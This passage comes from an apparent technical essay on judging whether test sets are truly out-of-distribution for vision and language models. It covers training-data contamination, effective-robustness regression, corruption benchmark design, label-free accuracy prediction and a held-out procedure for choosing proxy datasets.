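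Besides pure renditions, the natural-only set lacks ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with drawn elements, and their absence may account for part of the drop. Only 8% to 14% of the random web images were clear renditions by the classifiers' estimate, yet these images produced nearly the same accuracy as a mix with 23% clear renditions.

Someone who needs a model to recognise sketches should still take the web-trained one, but its score on ImageNet-Sketch is poor evidence about shifts that its training data didn't cover. If a comparison also includes models that haven't seen sketches, the test set is OOD for them and partly ID for the web-trained model, so the ranking will partly reflect which models have seen sketches.

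Li and colleagues ran three checks on LAION-C, their set of new image distortions. They searched the web-scale training data for distortions like those in the older ImageNet-C and easily found them. They compared how hard the two test sets were for the same models. They also measured each test set's distance from the training images in an embedding space, which was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The difficulty check is the weakest because they had tuned LAION-C's strongest distortions until either people or a standard model could only guess.

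LAION-C separates models well. Among nine web-trained models, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common OOD datasets. But to find distortions that these models had not been trained on, the researchers had to invent unrealistic ones that almost nobody will encounter in use, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. A high spread doesn't show whether coping with these distortions predicts coping with images from a new hospital or a new camera.

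### One ID test is not enough for models with different training data

Effective robustness, the gap between a model's OOD accuracy and what its ID accuracy predicts, suffers from the same problem. Shi and colleagues replace the single ID test with one for each training source. For two sources, the predicted OOD accuracy is

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*),

where *x* and *y* are the accuracies on the two ID tests, logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and expit reverses the logit. The weights and *b* come from a regression over many models, so the line becomes a plane.

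Suppose both weights are 0.5 and *b* is −0.5. A web-trained model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 75% on held-out web images has a predicted OOD accuracy of 56%. If it scores 57%, its effective robustness is 1 point. A line based on ImageNet accuracy alone might have predicted 45%, which would have put the model's effective robustness at 12 points.

Real CLIP models showed much the same thing. The table gives average effective robustness over four OOD test sets, in points.

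| CLIP models | ImageNet as the only ID test | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC (13 models) | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION (14 models) | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded, trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The downloaded models matter most here, because Shi and colleagues did not use them to fit the plane. The average doesn't show some misses, though, such as on ImageNet-R, where these models were still 7.5 points above the plane. The share of variation in ImageNet-R results that the prediction accounted for rose from 0.22 to 0.98 when the researchers added a LAION test to the ImageNet one. With 107 models in the regression, one extra term can't produce an increase that large by chance.

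The LAION test probably contains some renditions, in which case it also measures part of what a model learned from seeing renditions in training.

The method needs an ID test for every training source, so it doesn't work for models whose developers keep their training data private. Shi and colleagues also warn that their OOD test sets may no longer be OOD for models trained on web-scale data.

### Language models have the same problem

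For large language models, researchers often can't tell whether a dataset is out-of-distribution (OOD). *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two benchmarks are OOD for the models it tests. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, instead estimates the overlap between its images and the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine in ten of those models. For closed models, the evidence has to be indirect.

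*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on known data, which is the safest option. The training text consists of simple stories that should contain no typing errors, so a story with errors is OOD for that model by construction. But this approach tells you little about the large models people use.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for *semantic duplicates* in Olmo 3's public training data. These are training examples that teach the model what it needs to solve a test question, even if the wording is quite different. The search covered all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the main training text. Every problem in MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces.

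Developers usually filter out training text that shares long strings of characters or words with a test. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

The closest parallel to the drawings in CLIP's training data is an experiment in which the researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten versions of questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the rewritten questions. Each question had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate the researchers estimate for MBPP in real training data. Held-back benchmark questions are therefore not OOD for a model that has trained on others like them.

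In a related experiment with heavier exposure, accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points while accuracy on a similar benchmark stayed flat. This suggests the model had learned the benchmark more than the skill, although its scores on the second benchmark were close to chance throughout, which left little room for a difference to show. By contrast, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

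The researchers recommend also reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If only the score on the target benchmark rises, the gain is probably narrow. They also discuss the objection that developers may not care about out-of-distribution performance if they can bring every common task into the training data. That may be a sensible way to build a product, but a high score on those tasks is then an in-distribution result.

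### Does variety make a better proxy?

Researchers who create their own image corruptions can choose which ones to include. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked which choices best predict robustness to natural shifts. They began with 40 corruptions, such as blur, noise and rotation, and measured how much each pair overlapped.

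The overlap score measures how much training on one corruption helps with another. Suppose an ordinary model keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred images, a model trained on blur keeps 90%, and a model trained on noise keeps 70%. Training on noise then gives half the benefit of training on blur. If, on noisy images, training on blur gives 30% of the benefit of training on noise, the overlap is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4.

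They grouped the corruptions into six categories with similar overlaps, including blurs, spatial changes, lighting and colour. They then built thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from some or all of the categories, and measured how 21 image models' losses on each benchmark correlated with their losses on five natural test sets.

| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Mean correlation with natural shifts |
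|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Three categories, two from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| Six categories, two from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Six corruptions from six categories did better on average than the 15 in ImageNet-C. The mean correlation also fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the 12-corruption benchmarks became less balanced. This fits the theory of averaging, in which several similar tests add little.

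The choice of a particular benchmark mattered less. From the 18-corruption group, Laugros and colleagues picked the benchmark whose corruptions overlapped least within each category. Its correlation was 0.748, equal to the group's average.

The cue gets a "partly" in the opening table because the categories came from separately trained small networks, not from the 21 models in the test. But all the evidence that coverage, balance and size matter comes from those 21 models. Drawing thousands of benchmarks doesn't make up for having so few models, since a different set of 21 could shift all the correlations together. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11. Comparisons on shared models are more precise, but a lead of 0.046 over ImageNet-C is still small. The lead also reverses on ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of the original ImageNet test set, where ImageNet-C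 reached 0.857 and the 18-corruption benchmarks 0.785. The benchmarks were also judged against other OOD datasets, so the result is evidence that varied corruptions resemble natural test sets, not that either measures robustness.

### What if no labelled dataset fits?

A team may have plenty of data from where it will use the model, but no labels. Some methods try to predict the model's accuracy from this unlabelled data. One uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 90% of ID examples, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of its ID answers exceed. If only 70% of its answers on the new data exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method uses how often different models give the same answer.

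*ODP-Bench* tested ten such methods on its 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual performance for these two, which were among the four best overall.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with added corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
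| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but badly where a shortcut fails. This is probably because models are confident when they follow a shortcut. In CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, models tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. The methods still worked on PACS when it was split by type of object, which creates subgroups without a strong shortcut.

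So these predictions are least reliable in the cases that worry people most. Labelling a few hundred examples is often a better use of time. With 400 labels drawn at random from the new data, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever shortcuts the model uses.

### Testing a choice on models you held back

No cue is reliable enough to use without a check. The check below needs a criterion score for every model. Suppose a team has to rank 40 models and has five candidate OOD datasets.

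1. Write down the job, the criterion and the main comparison. If the criterion is reliance on shortcuts, name the shortcuts and how to combine them, since dropping answer length was enough to cost TriviaQA its lead.
2. Remove any candidate that the models' training data may already cover.
3. Split the models into two halves of 20, keeping versions of the same network together.
4. On the first half, find the single dataset and the pair of datasets that agree best with the criterion. Then fix both choices.
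5. On the second half, compare them with the average of all five datasets and with ID accuracy.
6. Resample the second half many times, recompute every difference each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95%. Draw whole families of models if some are related, and ignore pairs that match a model with itself.

Invented results might look like this. Twenty models make 190 pairs.

| Proxy | Tau, first half | Tau, second half | Pairs in the wrong order, second half | Lead over the full average, second half (95% interval) |
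|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen dataset | 0.66 | 0.56 | 42 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.18) |
| Chosen pair | 0.68 | 0.60 | 38 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Average of all five | 0.54 | 0.52 | 46 | – |
| ID accuracy | 0.42 | 0.40 | 57 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |

The chosen dataset led the average by 0.12 on the first half but by only 0.04 on the second, which suggests that most of the first lead was luck. The interval runs from a clear gain to a loss, with about ten more pairs in the wrong order, so this team can't claim that one dataset beats the average. It can't quite claim that the pair of datasets does either.

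Other results would justify other decisions:

- If the whole interval for the chosen dataset is above zero, the team can use that dataset alone to rank models like these. It has learned nothing about other jobs, such as estimating the loss of accuracy.
- If the interval is narrow and includes zero, the dataset and the average are about equally good, and the team can use whichever is cheaper.
- If the interval is wide, as here, the average is the safer default.
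- If nothing clearly beats ID accuracy, the team has no evidence that the OOD datasets improve the ranking. It may still need them to estimate losses.

Intervals will often be wide. With 20 test models and taus around 0.55, an interval of plus or minus 0.14 is realistic for two proxies that mostly agree. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 160 test models. A team with 40 models in total can learn a little more by swapping the two halves and repeating the test. If a different dataset comes out best each time, the choice is unstable.

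If the goal is to pick a single model, the team should measure how far the proxy's top model falls short of the best one on the criterion, averaged over many resamples, instead of using tau. A random split tests only whether the choice of dataset carries over to models of the same generation. Choosing the dataset on older models and testing it on newer ones is a harder test and closer to how people will use the dataset.

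### Why a lone public test set wears out

Even a dataset that passes can become a worse proxy for robustness once developers know that it alone decides the ranking, because some will tune their models to its format or train on similar examples. If each model's score is the sum of its robustness and an unrelated part that comes from the dataset's quirks, the score correlates with robustness at 0.89 when the quirk part's standard deviation across models is half that of robustness. The correlation falls to 0.71 if tuning makes the two standard deviations equal, and to 0.45 if the quirk part's becomes twice as large.

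If every developer gained the same amount from tuning, the ranking would stay the same, but every model would look more robust than it is. This can happen without anyone cheating. Olmo 3's training data, for example, contained duplicates even though its developers tried to remove them.

Averaging over five datasets reduces the gain from tuning to any one of them, though developers can tune to all five. A team that relies on a single dataset can protect it by keeping it private or by replacing the questions regularly, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend for benchmarks in general. The team should also repeat the comparison with the criterion for each new generation of models, because the old result describes models that are no longer under consideration.
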